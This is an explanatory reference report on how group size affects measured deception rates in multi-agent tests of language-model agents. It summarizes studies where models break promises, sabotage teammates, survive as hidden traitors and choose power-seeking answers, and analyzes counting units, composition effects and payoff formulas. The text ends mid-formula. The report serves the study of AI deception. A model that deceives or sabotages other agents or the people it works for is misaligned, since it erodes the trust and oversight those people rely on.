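# How many agents a multi-agent test needs before its deception rates can be trusted

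## What is a deception rate, and what could group size do to it?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads a description of its situation, chooses what to say or do, and then reads the result. To learn how these agents treat one another, researchers put several of them in a simulated game or job and measure the deception rate, which is how often the agents mislead each other. Most published rates come from groups of three to twelve agents, but people usually want to know whether agents would mislead each other as often in a system of fifty or five thousand.

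In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models on the Diner's Dilemma, a game in which five agents split a restaurant bill equally and each can order a cheap dish or an expensive one. The group does better if everyone orders cheap, but each agent gains by ordering the expensive dish, since the others pay most of the difference. In every round, the agents each write a private plan, announce in turn what they will order, and then place their orders after seeing all five announcements. The researchers ran the ten-round game twenty times for each model.

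A run is one complete simulation of a group, here ten rounds of dinner. Group size, or n, is the number of agents in the group, here five. An agent that announces the cheap dish and then orders the expensive one has broken a promise, and Shi and colleagues count that decision as deceptive. By this count, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 deceived in 96.7% of its decisions.

### Ways of counting

In ordinary speech, deceiving someone means intentionally making them believe something false. Researchers cannot observe intent directly, so they count something else instead.

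The most mechanical method compares what an agent announces with what it then does. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) applies it to a sustainability game in which agents declare their next move, including whom they will attack. Declarations were false 44% of the time when the rules did not give permission to lie and 65% of the time when they did. The method also distinguishes kinds of lie: a bluff (a threat the agent does not carry out), a diversion (an attack on someone other than the announced target) and a backstab (an attack after a signal of peace).

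A mismatch between what an agent promises and what it does may be a change of mind rather than a lie. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 had already planned in private to break the promise in more than 90% of the cases where it broke one. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one agent must make a sacrifice or all lose, the figure was only 4.5%. The model generated the text of these plans, so they are self-reports. A mismatch also need not hurt anyone. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of its promises in the Diner's Dilemma by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, and its groups earned an average of 2.99 points per agent, compared with 2.00 for GPT-5.2's groups.

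Free conversation often contains no announcement to check, so researchers give the transcript to another language model, the judge, which labels what each agent said. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, used the labels falsification (stating something false), concealment (leaving out a relevant fact) and equivocation (vague talk that misleads while staying technically true). The rate depends heavily on which labels count. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026), in *LieCraft*, had a judge sort the speech of twelve models in a five-player game with secret roles. Outright falsehood made up no more than 9% of any model's successful deceptive speech, so a count of lies alone would have missed nearly all of it. The judge agreed closely with human coders on 100 passages.

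Two difficulties remain with judges. The first is that a false statement may be an honest error. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) therefore asks each model a neutral question first and scores only the situations in which the model demonstrably knew the truth. The second, harder difficulty is that a judge that labels messages cannot detect deception by silence. Shi's (2026) master's thesis, *The Structure of Deception*, describes agents whose planned deception consisted of saying nothing.

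Another measure, used in games with hidden roles, is how often deception succeeds. In *The Traitors*, Curvo (2025) secretly made three of ten agents traitors and recorded how many of them survived to the end. When OpenAI's GPT-4o played all ten agents, 93% of traitors survived, compared with 33% when DeepSeek-V3 did. The gap may partly reflect skill at lying, but survival also depends on how the loyal agents vote. GPT-4o's loyal agents cast only 10% of their votes against actual traitors, compared with 56% for DeepSeek-V3's.

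The methods can rank the same models in opposite orders. In Olson and colleagues' game, players choose before each mission whether to cooperate or to sabotage in secret. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to cooperate 95% of the time, the most of the twelve models, but was the most effective saboteur when it chose to sabotage. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated only 20% of the time and deceived less well.

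### Decisions, agents and runs

A deception rate also depends on its denominator, which may be decisions, agents or runs, so the same events can give very different figures. In an example made up for this report, five agents each make one promise at each of ten dinners in a single run. If one agent breaks all ten of its promises and the others break none, 20% of decisions are deceptive, 20% of agents have deceived at least once, and 100% of runs contain deception. If each agent instead breaks two promises, the rate per decision is still 20% but the rate per agent is 100%, so a 20% figure on its own could describe either case.

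Real data show similar gaps. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), groups of agents vote on what is true, with and without deception in the group. Deception cut individual votes for the truth from 1,080 to 351 (32.5% of the original number) and runs with a majority for the truth from 261 to 51 (19.5%). The majority rule made the proportional drop larger for groups than for individual votes. The counts were calculated for this reference from the paper's published losses and percentages.

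Authors do not always state the unit clearly. Shi and colleagues use "trial" both for a run of ten rounds and for one agent's turn in one round, so their 96.7% of "trials" is a share of 1,000 decisions, not 20 runs. Some measures also have a denominator that changes with the results. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* defines its deception rate over all scored rounds but its success rate only over rounds that contain a lie. If a model lied once in 64 rounds and the lie succeeded, its deception rate would be about 1.6% and its success rate 100% (again an assumed example).

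### What "group size" can refer to

All five diners act, and what one announces becomes part of what the next one reads. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different design that needs only one agent. A model reads what it has supposedly promised and what the others have promised, then chooses its action. Each combination of promises is a case. The other agents exist only as a number in the prompt, so increasing the group size n just changes a sentence. When agents really interact, a larger n also changes what the others do and how much each agent has to read before it decides.

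In games that assign secret roles, changing the group size can also change the number or share of deceivers. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports a pilot of a game based on *Among Us*, in which hidden impostors try to eliminate a crew. Two impostors won all five matches against four crewmates, four of five against five crewmates, and two of five against six. As the group grew from six to eight players, the impostors' share of it fell from a third to a quarter, so the pilot cannot separate the effects of the two changes. With five matches at each size, the decline in wins may also be luck. Keeping the share constant would require more impostors, who could then cover for one another in new ways.

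Some tests don't fix the number of deceivers. Tekofsky, in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, describes twelve agents that built a computer game together over several days. Each agent secretly rolled a die every day and became a saboteur if it rolled a one, so the number of saboteurs depended on chance, and at least three of the models never got the role. The total number of agents may also change during a test. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, start the party game Werewolf with eight players, two of them werewolves, but night attacks and daytime votes remove players, so the group shrinks as the game goes on.

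### Precise, stable, transferable

Trusting a deception rate can mean three different things. A rate is precise if sampling noise is small, so repeating the same test would give nearly the same figure. It is stable if the figure would be the same at other group sizes. It is transferable if it also holds for deployed systems. A rate can have any one of these properties without the others.

Precision is the easiest to quantify. Fauchard and colleagues played 30 games in each setting, and a 70% win rate for the villagers had a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 83%. Curvo, with ten runs per model, reports a traitor survival rate of 33% with a standard deviation of 37 points, and says the sample is too small for definitive significance tests. Two tests this noisy could give very different rates for five agents and fifty even if the true rate were the same.

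A precise rate may hold only in the test that produced it. In a five-agent game called the Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the smallest effort in the group, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its promises. That rate looks very precise, though the promises came from only twenty runs. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, also with five agents, the same model broke 61.9% of its promises. The perfect record in the first game doesn't predict this result, or what fifty agents would do in either game.

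A deception rate can also be stable across group sizes without being useful. Curvo also scores how often traitors get loyal players eliminated, and all three models reached the maximum of 1.00. A score already at its maximum could stay there at many group sizes and still be of little use for judging any deployed system. Conversely, a company that runs five agents can make good use of a rate measured on a faithful five-agent copy of its system, even if the rate would double with fifty agents.

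A test result can fail to transfer to a new setting even when group size stays the same. Olson and colleagues kept their rules and their five players and changed only the story around them. Google's Gemma 3 27B chose the cooperative role 15% of the time when the story was about finance and almost every time when it was about insurance. The authors worry that models recognise when they are in a game and play a part, so they set most of their stories in ordinary working life. *DecepEval* (2026) covers 28 professional scenarios and compares neutral versions of each task with versions that add pressure, incentive, opportunity or conflict. The additions raised deception even in models that rarely deceived without them. A low deception rate in a neutral test is therefore weak evidence about a deployment where something is at stake, whatever the number of agents.

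### The sizes in use

Deception studies of 2025 and 2026 have used small groups, and often few runs.

| Study | Group size | Who can deceive | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, one-shot promises | 3–10, with one acting and the rest only in the prompt | the one that acts | none; 5 answers per case |
| Milkowski and Weninger | 4–8, all acting | 1–3 impostors | 100 per configuration |
| Shi and colleagues, repeated games | 5, all acting | everyone | 20 per condition |
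| Olson and colleagues | 5, all acting | whoever picks the role | over 1,000 in total |
| *Lies We Can See*, pilot | 6–8, all acting | 2 impostors | 5 per size |
| Fauchard and colleagues | 8, all acting | 2 werewolves by role | 30 per setting |
| Curvo | 10, all acting | 3 traitors | 10 per model |
| Tekofsky | 12, all acting | by daily die roll | 1, over several days |

Only three of these vary the group size, and the only one of the three that goes above eight uses hypothetical agents. One reason is the computation required, which *Lies We Can See* reports grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. Its voting screen also has room for only eight players. Curvo reports an average of 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for a single ten-agent run.

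Very little direct evidence supports applying a test's deception rates to larger groups, and the general claims about group size conflict. Shi and colleagues, studying one-shot promises, report that lying rates stay stable from three to ten agents. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied how populations of agents settle on a shared word, and in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* they call group size "a key driver of multi-agent dynamics". The stable rates come from one model reading about other agents, while the word experiments used agents that interact but have no reason to lie. A test with only five agents may be enough if the stability carries over to agents that interact, but it may not be if deception spreads through a group as word choices do.

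## Do models break promises more often with ten agents than with three?

On average, they do not. The evidence comes from one experiment, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, in which Shi and colleagues tested nine models in groups of three to ten agents. The average share of broken promises hardly changed with group size, but some individual models' rates changed between three and ten agents, by as much as 21.7 percentage points in a single game. Part of these changes comes from how the test counts its cases and would appear even if a model behaved the same way at every group size.

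### How the test works

The researchers used six standard games, three of which offer two actions. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, an agent that volunteers gets $0, and an agent that doesn't gets $1 if somebody else volunteers and loses $5 if nobody does. In the Diner's Dilemma, the expensive dish gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, and the cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. In El Farol Bar, an agent that goes out gets $10 if fewer than half of the agents go and loses $5 otherwise, and an agent that stays at home gets $0.

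In the other three games, each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 5. In the Tragedy of the Commons, the number is how many fish the agent takes from a lake that collapses if the total catch exceeds three per agent. In Public Goods, it is how many tokens the agent puts into a shared pot. In the Weakest Link, it is how much effort the agent makes, and the smallest effort in the group sets everyone's reward.

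Each test is one question to one model, which only reads about the other agents. The prompt contains the rules, the action that the model has "publicly announced", and how many other agents announced each action. The model then gives its actual action and a brief reason. The researchers assigned the model's announcement, so the model never made it itself.

Assigning the announcements gives every model the same cases. If the models chose their own promises, differences in lying rates might only reflect differences in what they promised. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks assigned promises would probably break its own too. In his thesis, Shi lists assigning the promises as a limitation, since an agent might treat its own promises differently.

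In a two-action game, the tested agent can announce either action, and anywhere from 0 to n − 1 of the other agents can announce a given action. That makes 2n cases: six with three agents, ten with five and twenty with ten. The paper's table of sample sizes lists only n + 1 per game, the number of different announcement profiles for the whole group. Each mixed profile makes two cases because the tested agent may have announced either action. The published rates confirm the larger count, since a rate of 16.7% is one case in six and could not come from four cases.

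The researchers asked the model each question five times, with its usual randomness, and took the most common answer as its decision. If answers tied, which can happen only in the number games, they took the smallest number. The deception rate in this study is the share of cases in which the chosen answer broke the promise, with every case in a game counting equally.

Taking the majority of several answers can make a model look more consistent than it is. Suppose a model would break its promise in 60% of its answers to a certain question. The majority of five answers would then break the promise 68% of the time. If the single-answer rate were 80%, the majority rate would be 94%. A deployed agent usually answers once, so the lower, single-answer rate would apply to it.

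How much this matters depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all five times in 92.7% of cases, while Qwen3-30B, the smaller of two Alibaba models, did so in only 22.2%. These figures need some caution because the paper's breakdowns by model and by game cover almost exactly the same cases but cannot both be right. Agreement averages about 62% over the nine models, yet it is at least 70% in every game at every group size.

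### The average over models

Averaged over all nine models and six games, the deception rate was 56.7% with three agents, 56.0% with four and 57.1% with five. For larger groups the researchers kept only the three two-action games, because the possible combinations of announcements in the number games multiply too quickly.

Those averages also stay within a fairly narrow range from three to ten agents. The rate ranged from 50.0% to 54.2% in the Diner's Dilemma and from 35.2% to 41.1% in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where it was 36.7% with ten agents. It varied most in El Farol Bar, falling from 70.4% with three agents to 63.9% with ten, with a low of 61.7% at nine. Shi and colleagues describe a decline of 8.6 points "from 3 to 10 agents", but that is the difference between the highest and lowest rates, and the decline from three agents to ten is 6.5 points.

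Shi and colleagues conclude that the models' deceptive behaviour is stable across group sizes, with no systematic trend beyond sampling noise. They didn't formally test this, and the section "How can a real trend be told from sampling noise?" explains how one could. Their conclusion is a reasonable description of the averages. Even in El Farol Bar, most of the decline happens by six agents, and the rate then stays within about two points.

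### Individual models

The rate changed for some of the models in that average. The table gives each model's rate over all six games, along with the changes, which were calculated for this reference from the published rates.

| Model | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents | Change, 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.5% | 57.6% | 57.6% | +3.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 52.3% | 49.7% | 60.0% | +7.7 |
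| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 67.7% | 68.6% | +0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 63.7% | 64.1% | +0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 54.4% | 55.3% | 56.7% | +2.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.8% | 58.8% | 56.0% | −5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.3% | 54.2% | 59.4% | +3.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 32.5% | 30.4% | 25.1% | −7.4 |

DeepSeek's rise and Qwen3-30B's fall almost cancel, so the mean moves by only 0.4 points. Shi and colleagues write that overall lying rates vary by less than 3.3 points between three and five agents, but this is false for three of the nine models. The average absolute change across the nine is 3.3 points, so the stated bound may be a mislabelled average.

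A seven-point change can come from very few decisions. Each game makes up a sixth of a model's overall rate, however many cases the game contains. With three agents, one changed decision in a two-action game moves the rate for that game by 16.7 points and the overall rate by 2.8. In the Tragedy of the Commons with five agents, where each model faced 126 cases, one changed decision moves the overall rate by about 0.1 points.

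DeepSeek's rise comes entirely from the three two-action games, where it broke 9 of 18 promises with three agents and 21 of 30 with five. Those games added ten points to its overall rate, and the number games lowered it by about two. The rise did not continue in the Diner's Dilemma, where DeepSeek broke 80% of its promises with five agents, 50% with seven and 38.9% with nine. A sweep that ended at five agents would have suggested that DeepSeek lies more in larger groups, but the extended sweep does not support that conclusion.

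Qwen3-30B's rate fell for a different reason. In the Volunteer's Dilemma it broke one promise out of six with three agents and one out of ten with five. In the Diner's Dilemma it broke two out of six and then two out of ten. The number of broken promises stayed the same in each game, so the rates fell only because there were more promises to count. These two drops account for 3.3 of the 7.4 points by which the model's overall rate fell.

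### How a fixed habit produces a changing rate

Qwen3-30B's results in its two games look like a composition effect, where an average rate changes because the mix of cases changes, while behaviour in each case stays the same. The effect is clearest in models whose rates follow an exact formula.

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, an agent that always chooses the better-paying action, whatever it announced, breaks 50% of its promises at every group size. Suppose k of the other agents have announced that they will volunteer. The agent earns more by volunteering if k is zero and by not volunteering otherwise. For each value of k, one of its two possible announcements matches the better-paying action and the other doesn't, so it breaks one promise in two. In a group of n agents, k ranges from 0 to n − 1, so the agent breaks n promises out of 2n.

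The promise-breaking rate of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in the Volunteer's Dilemma is 50.0% at all eight group sizes. At three to five agents, where the researchers also recorded who gained from each lie, the model gained from every lie it told.

GPT-5's rate of broken promises rises from 33.3% with three agents to 37.5% with four, 40.0% with five and 45.0% with ten. Every value equals (n − 1)/(2n), where n is the number of agents. With three to five agents, every lie GPT-5 told benefited it, and it passed up exactly one lie that would have.

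Either of two simple rules could produce this series. GPT-5 may keep its word whenever no other agent has offered to volunteer, even if it said it wouldn't volunteer either and keeping its word means everyone loses $5. Or it may keep its promise to volunteer when only one other agent has made the same promise, perhaps in case that agent backs out. The published totals fit both rules equally well. Under either rule, the exception applies to a single case, whether the prompt mentions two other agents or nine.

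The same reasoning works for any two-action game in this test. Let L be the rate that a rule would give without exceptions, and let c be the number of exceptional cases, with c staying the same as the group grows. Each exception is one case out of 2n, so

rate at group size n = L + c/(2n) if the exceptions are additional broken promises, and

rate at group size n = L − c/(2n) if they are promises kept.

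If exceptions go both ways, c is the difference between the two counts. In both formulas, the rate differs from L, its limit in large groups, by c/(2n). When c is 1, that gap is 16.7 points for three agents, 10 for five, 5 for ten and 1 for fifty. A researcher who tested GPT-5 at three and ten agents would find that its rate rose by 11.7 points and might conclude that larger groups make it less honest, although the same rule fits all the numbers.

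The rates for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B approach 50% from above. In the Diner's Dilemma they fall from 66.7% with three agents to 55.0% with ten, and they equal (n + 1)/(2n) at every group size, where n is the number of agents. For three to five agents, the recorded gains and losses show which promises Llama broke. At each of these sizes, it ordered the cheap dish every time it had announced the expensive one, which makes n broken promises, and it ordered the expensive dish after announcing the cheap one only once.

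The limit can also be a value other than 50%. In El Farol Bar, Alibaba's larger model, Qwen3-235B, did the opposite of what it had announced in all but one case at seven of the eight group sizes, and in all but two cases with nine agents. Its rate climbs towards 100% as agents are added because the one kept promise becomes a smaller share of the total.

| Promises broken in a group of | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Formula |
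|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Volunteer's Dilemma | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | n − 1 |
| GPT-5-mini, Volunteer's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | n |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Diner's Dilemma | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | n + 1 |
| Qwen3-235B, El Farol Bar | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 19 | 2n − 1 (2n − 2 at nine) |
| Cases in each game | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 2n |

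The counts and formulas were calculated for this reference from the rates that Shi and colleagues published. Some models approach their limits from below and others from above, so composition effects partly cancel in the average over models, as do the larger changes between three and five agents. The researchers note that an earlier evaluation showed a "compositional decline" in the Volunteer's Dilemma and that their corrected data do not show one. That holds for the average, but GPT-5's rise in the same game is still compositional if the model's rule stayed fixed.

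### Where the formula stops working

A trend in small groups may not continue in larger ones. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three OpenAI models, broke n − 2 promises at every group size from three to six, so its rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. The same pattern would have given 40% with ten agents, but the rate was 16.7% with nine and 25.0% with ten. Qwen3-235B broke no promises in this game with three or four agents, a quarter of them with six and with eight, and 5% with ten, so a test with only three agents would have missed its broken promises. The swings may be noise because there were so few cases at each size, but neither series supports a claim that the model's rate is stable.

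Claude's results in El Farol Bar are harder to interpret. It did the opposite of what it announced in all six cases with three agents (100%) and in 16 of 20 cases with ten (80%). With three, four and five agents, Claude told every lie that paid, plus three, four and four lies, respectively, that lost it money. Assuming it kept telling every lie that paid, it told 4, 4, 5, 4 and 6 losing lies with six to ten agents, respectively. The number of losing lies grew more slowly than the number of cases, which pulled the rate down. If that number had stayed at three, the rate would have fallen further, to 65% with ten agents.

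However, Claude also had more opportunities to harm itself by reversing its announcement, ten in the largest group compared with three in the smallest. It took all three in the smallest group and, on the same assumption, six of the ten in the largest, so its rate of losing lies per opportunity fell from 100% to 60%.

Whether Claude's conduct changed between three agents and ten depends on which cases count as the same. One other agent going is half of the others in a group of three, but one in nine in a group of ten. A model that responds to the number of other agents going and a model that responds to the proportion could behave identically in a small group and differently in a large one. Telling them apart requires the decision in each individual case, and the published tables contain only totals. Cases are easier to match in the Volunteer's Dilemma, because the important distinction is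 whether anyone volunteers, which means the same thing at every group size.

### What an overall rate cannot detect

GPT-5-mini's overall rate of broken promises was 66.7% at three, four and five agents, the steadiest result in the study. This is the rate expected from an agent that ignores its own announcements. In a two-action game, such an agent breaks half of its promises, because the other half match its action by chance. In a game with six possible numbers, it breaks five in six, or 83.3%. The average over three games of each kind is 66.7%.

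An agent that chose its actions at random would also average 66.7%. GPT-5-mini is not choosing at random, since nearly all of its lies in the two-action games increased its payoff. But its steady overall rate shows only that the assigned promises had almost no influence on its choices.

This makes the overall rate a poor way to detect the effects of group size. A model that always volunteered in a group of three and never volunteered in a group of ten would have reversed its behaviour, but its deception rate would be 50% in both groups. The real data show a similar problem when models are compared. With ten agents in the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5-mini and Llama have deception rates of 50% and 55%. At three to five agents, where their choices can be reconstructed, GPT-5-mini always ordered the expensive dish and Llama almost always ordered the cheap one.

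Because a single rate hides such differences, Shi and colleagues divide the lies into four kinds. Win-win lies benefit the agent without harming the group, selfish lies benefit the agent at the group's expense, altruistic lies help the group without benefiting the agent, and sabotaging lies benefit neither. For each kind, they calculate an exploitation rate, which is how often a model tells that kind of lie when it has the opportunity. Across all models, sizes and games, the rates were 72.9% for win-win lies, 38.4% for selfish lies, 27.7% for altruistic lies and 19.3% for sabotaging lies.

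Exploitation rates avoid only part of the composition problem, because a game with no opportunity for a selfish lie no longer lowers the selfish rate. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5 had as many opportunities for a win-win lie as there were agents and took all but one, so its exploitation rate was 67% with three agents and 80% with five. Here too, it may have followed the same rule at both sizes.

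The researchers report that each model's exploitation rates changed by less than five points between three and five agents. Rates in individual games changed more. In El Farol Bar, Llama told a sabotaging lie in two of its three opportunities with three agents, and in one of five with five agents. For groups of six to ten, the researchers published only overall rates, so readers cannot check whether the kinds of lie stayed the same.

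The models' written explanations provide another check on whether the character of their lies changed. The researchers had GPT-5.1 score each explanation from 1 to 5 on how far it acknowledged breaking a promise, with 1 meaning that it never mentioned the announcement. Between three and five agents, the share of lies scoring 1 changed by less than five percentage points for eight of the nine models. For Qwen3-30B it rose from 46% to 68%, a large change that the paper's general statement about stability omits.

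These scores seem to include explanations for answers that kept the promise but lost the vote. The researchers scored 745 explanations for GPT-5-mini with three agents, exactly five times the 149 cases in which its winning answer was a lie, which suggests that they scored all five explanations in each case. One of their printed examples fits this reading. In it, Qwen3-30B argues for keeping its promise to catch no fish, but the label records a catch of five. The problem would be largest for Qwen3-30B, whose answers agreed least with one another.

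### Reading about nine agents

There is also an unresolved detail in the Diner's Dilemma prompt. As printed in the paper, the rules refer to "N diners" but divide the total bill by "5 diners". If the experiment's code left the five in place at every size, a model in a group of three read rules that contradicted themselves. The paper does not say whether the code replaced it, and the authors have published the code, where this can be checked. The error would not have changed which dish paid better. Ordering the expensive dish instead of the cheap one gains an agent $3.00 with three diners and $4.40 with ten, and with a fixed five it would seem to gain $3.80. It could have weakened the test all the same, because part of what a larger group is supposed to change would have stayed constant in the prompt. (Payoffs that shift with group size are taken up in "Why can a rate move when the agents'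 dispositions do not?".)

Shi and colleagues argue that testing one model against a written list of announcements is strategically equivalent to testing a whole group, because payoffs in these games depend only on how many agents choose each action. The argument is sound for the payoffs, but it doesn't cover how real agents would respond to one another. In this experiment, no agent can persuade another, copy it or punish it for an earlier lie, and each game lasts one round, so breaking a promise carries no later penalty.

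The model also reads a short summary of the announcements whatever the group size, so a group of ten is no harder to follow than a group of three. The test weights all cases equally, however rarely they would occur. With ten agents, "none of the other nine offers to volunteer" counts as much as "four of them do". If each of the nine independently offered with a probability of one half, the first would occur about once in 500 games and the second about once in four.

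The experiment gives fair evidence that telling a model it is one of ten agents, instead of one of three, does not make models in general more likely to break an assigned promise. The evidence is much weaker for a particular model in a particular game, where the rates at three and ten agents may differ greatly. The experiment did not measure what happens when all ten agents are models that make their own promises and react to everyone else's.

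## Why can a rate move when the agents' dispositions do not?

A composition effect changes a deception rate by changing the mix of cases. The unit of counting, the payoffs, the odds of the game and the voting rule can also change the rate as the group grows, even if every agent keeps the same habits. Each of these effects follows a formula, so researchers can calculate its expected size before they run a sweep. The figures derived from the formulas below are this reference's own calculations.

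### Counting runs instead of agents

Suppose that each agent deceives someone during a run with probability p, independently of the others. All n agents then stay honest with probability (1 − p)^n, so

share of runs with at least one deceiver = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each agent has a 2% chance of deceiving, at least one agent deceives in 5.9% of runs with three agents, 18.3% with ten and 86.7% with a hundred. The share of agents that deceive is 2% throughout. Extra rounds have the same effect as extra agents. If 2% is the chance per decision, five agents that each decide ten times produce some deception in 63.6% of runs.

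The simplest correction is to count deceptive agents or decisions instead of runs. If a paper gives only P, the share of runs with any deception, a reader can calculate the per-agent rate as p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n), where n is the number of agents in each run. For example, 18.3% of ten-agent runs corresponds to 2% of agents.

That conversion needs independent agents, and agents in one run are seldom independent. They read the same instructions and one another's messages, and they are often copies of one model. Suppose that one run in ten contains a temptation, to which each agent gives in with probability 20%, and that nobody deceives in the other runs. The average agent still deceives 2% of the time. But the share of runs with deception is now 4.9% with three agents, 8.9% with ten and 10.0% with a hundred, and it can never pass 10%. The conversion would turn the ten-agent figure into 0.9%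 of agents, less than half the true rate. (The usual measure of likeness within a run, the intraclass correlation, comes up in "How can a real trend be told from sampling noise?".)

Correcting for the rise in the share of runs with a lie is sometimes a mistake. If one lie is enough to cause harm, the operator of a hundred-agent system needs to know that at least one agent lies in 86.7% of runs, because the 2% rate per agent would be falsely reassuring.

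Developers of single models face a similar problem, because they test hundreds or thousands of queries and then answer billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query its own "elicitation probability", which is how often the model's answers to that query show the unwanted behaviour. If the model answers each of n queries once, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

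1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Much of the risk often comes from a few queries that are very likely to trigger the behaviour, and a small test can easily miss them. If one query in 10,000 always triggered the behaviour and the rest never did, a test of 100 queries would have about a 1% chance of including such a query, while a test of 100,000 would almost certainly include one.

Jones and colleagues forecast these rare queries from the worst ones in the test. They convert each query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. Near the top of the range, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall in a roughly straight line as the score rises. They extend this line to estimate the score that only one query in, say, 100,000 would exceed. In tests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, they used 900 queries to forecast the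 riskiest of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking and similar answers under different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer). The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) states that the method assumes the line stays straight as far as the forecast extends and the test includes the kinds of task that will score highest in deployment. If a dangerous kind of task is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment, the forecast may be much too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead estimates the probability of individual rare events directly, using a simulation technique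 from statistical physics.

Neither approach predicts what happens when a group grows. Jones and colleagues use n for the number of separate queries drawn from one distribution. Researchers could treat a five-agent run as one query and forecast how often deception would appear in a million such runs. But a run with a hundred agents is a different kind of query, and the five-agent test contains no examples of it.

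### Payoffs that grow with the group

In the Public Goods game that Shi and colleagues used, the shared pot grows by half and the agents then split it equally. An agent that withholds one promised token keeps that token and loses its share of the 1.5 tokens that the pot would have paid out. Ordering the expensive dish in the Diner's Dilemma adds $5 of enjoyment and $6 to a bill that everyone splits. So

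gain from withholding one token = 1 − 1.5/n

gain from ordering the expensive dish = 5 − 6/n.

| Agents | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from withholding one token | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.985 |
| Gain from ordering the expensive dish | $3.00 | $3.80 | $4.40 | $4.94 |

An agent that breaks a promise only when it gains more than $4 would order the cheap dish, as promised, in groups of up to six and the expensive one in larger groups. Its deception rate would jump when the group grew from six to seven, even though its $4 threshold had stayed the same.

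An agent that takes any gain, however small, would act the same in every group of two or more, because both acts always bring it a gain. Several of the tested models seem to be like this. Four of the nine broke 82% or 83% of their promises in Public Goods at three, four and five agents, which is about what an agent that never contributes would break. Averaged over all nine models, the rate fell from 55.7% with three agents to 54.1% with five, while the gain per token rose by 40%. This is some evidence against a strong effect of incentives, but it covers a narrow range of group sizes, and four of the models had almost no room to lie more.

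Group size changes the harm from withholding a token as well as the gain. In a group of three, each of the other agents loses 0.50 tokens, for a total of 1.00. In a group of ten, each loses 0.15, for a total of 1.35. An agent that cares about harm to each individual would find the lie easier to justify in the larger group, while one that cares about total harm would find it harder.

Incentives can depend on group size even when the payoffs do not mention it. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where staying out risks $5 to gain $1, an agent should be indifferent when the chance that nobody else volunteers is one in six. If all n agents volunteer with the same probability q, this requires

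(1 − q)^(n − 1) = 1/6,

so q is 59% with three agents and 18% with ten. If every agent had promised to volunteer and then played this way, the group would break 41% of its promises at the smaller size and 82% at the larger, with every agent pursuing its own payoff by the same reasoning. Shi's one-shot test excludes this effect as long as the model takes the other agents' announcements at face value.

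Economists faced the same problem in experiments with people. They measure the incentive to contribute by the marginal per-capita return, the amount a contributor gets back from each unit put into the pot. With a fixed multiplier of 1.5, this return is 0.50 in a group of three and 0.15 in a group of ten, so the two groups differ in incentive as well as size. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) varied the two separately. Larger groups did worse when the return fell as the group grew, but the study found no effect of group size alone.

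Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, extended the work to groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Holding the return at 0.3 across those groups requires multipliers of 1.2, 3, 12 and 30. According to the summary in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, the groups of 40 and 100 provided the public good more efficiently at that return than the groups of 4 and 10. At a return of 0.75, group size made no significant difference.

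These results show that the sign of a group size effect can depend on what the experimenter holds constant. With a fixed multiplier, the return falls as the group grows and cooperation should fall too, but larger groups did at least as well as small ones when the return was held fixed. The results don't predict a deception rate, because they come from people withholding money rather than language models breaking promises.

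### The odds built into a game

In games with hidden roles, the deceivers' win rate would change with group size even if everyone voted at random. The arithmetic is simplest in Mafia, also called Werewolf, where all the players vote to eliminate someone each day, and the secret mafiosi eliminate one of the other players, the citizens, each night.

Take one mafioso among n players, with the day vote first. A random vote spares the mafioso with probability (n − 1)/n. A citizen goes that day and another that night, which leaves the same game with two fewer players. The mafioso's chance of winning is therefore

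w(n) = ((n − 1)/n) · w(n − 2).

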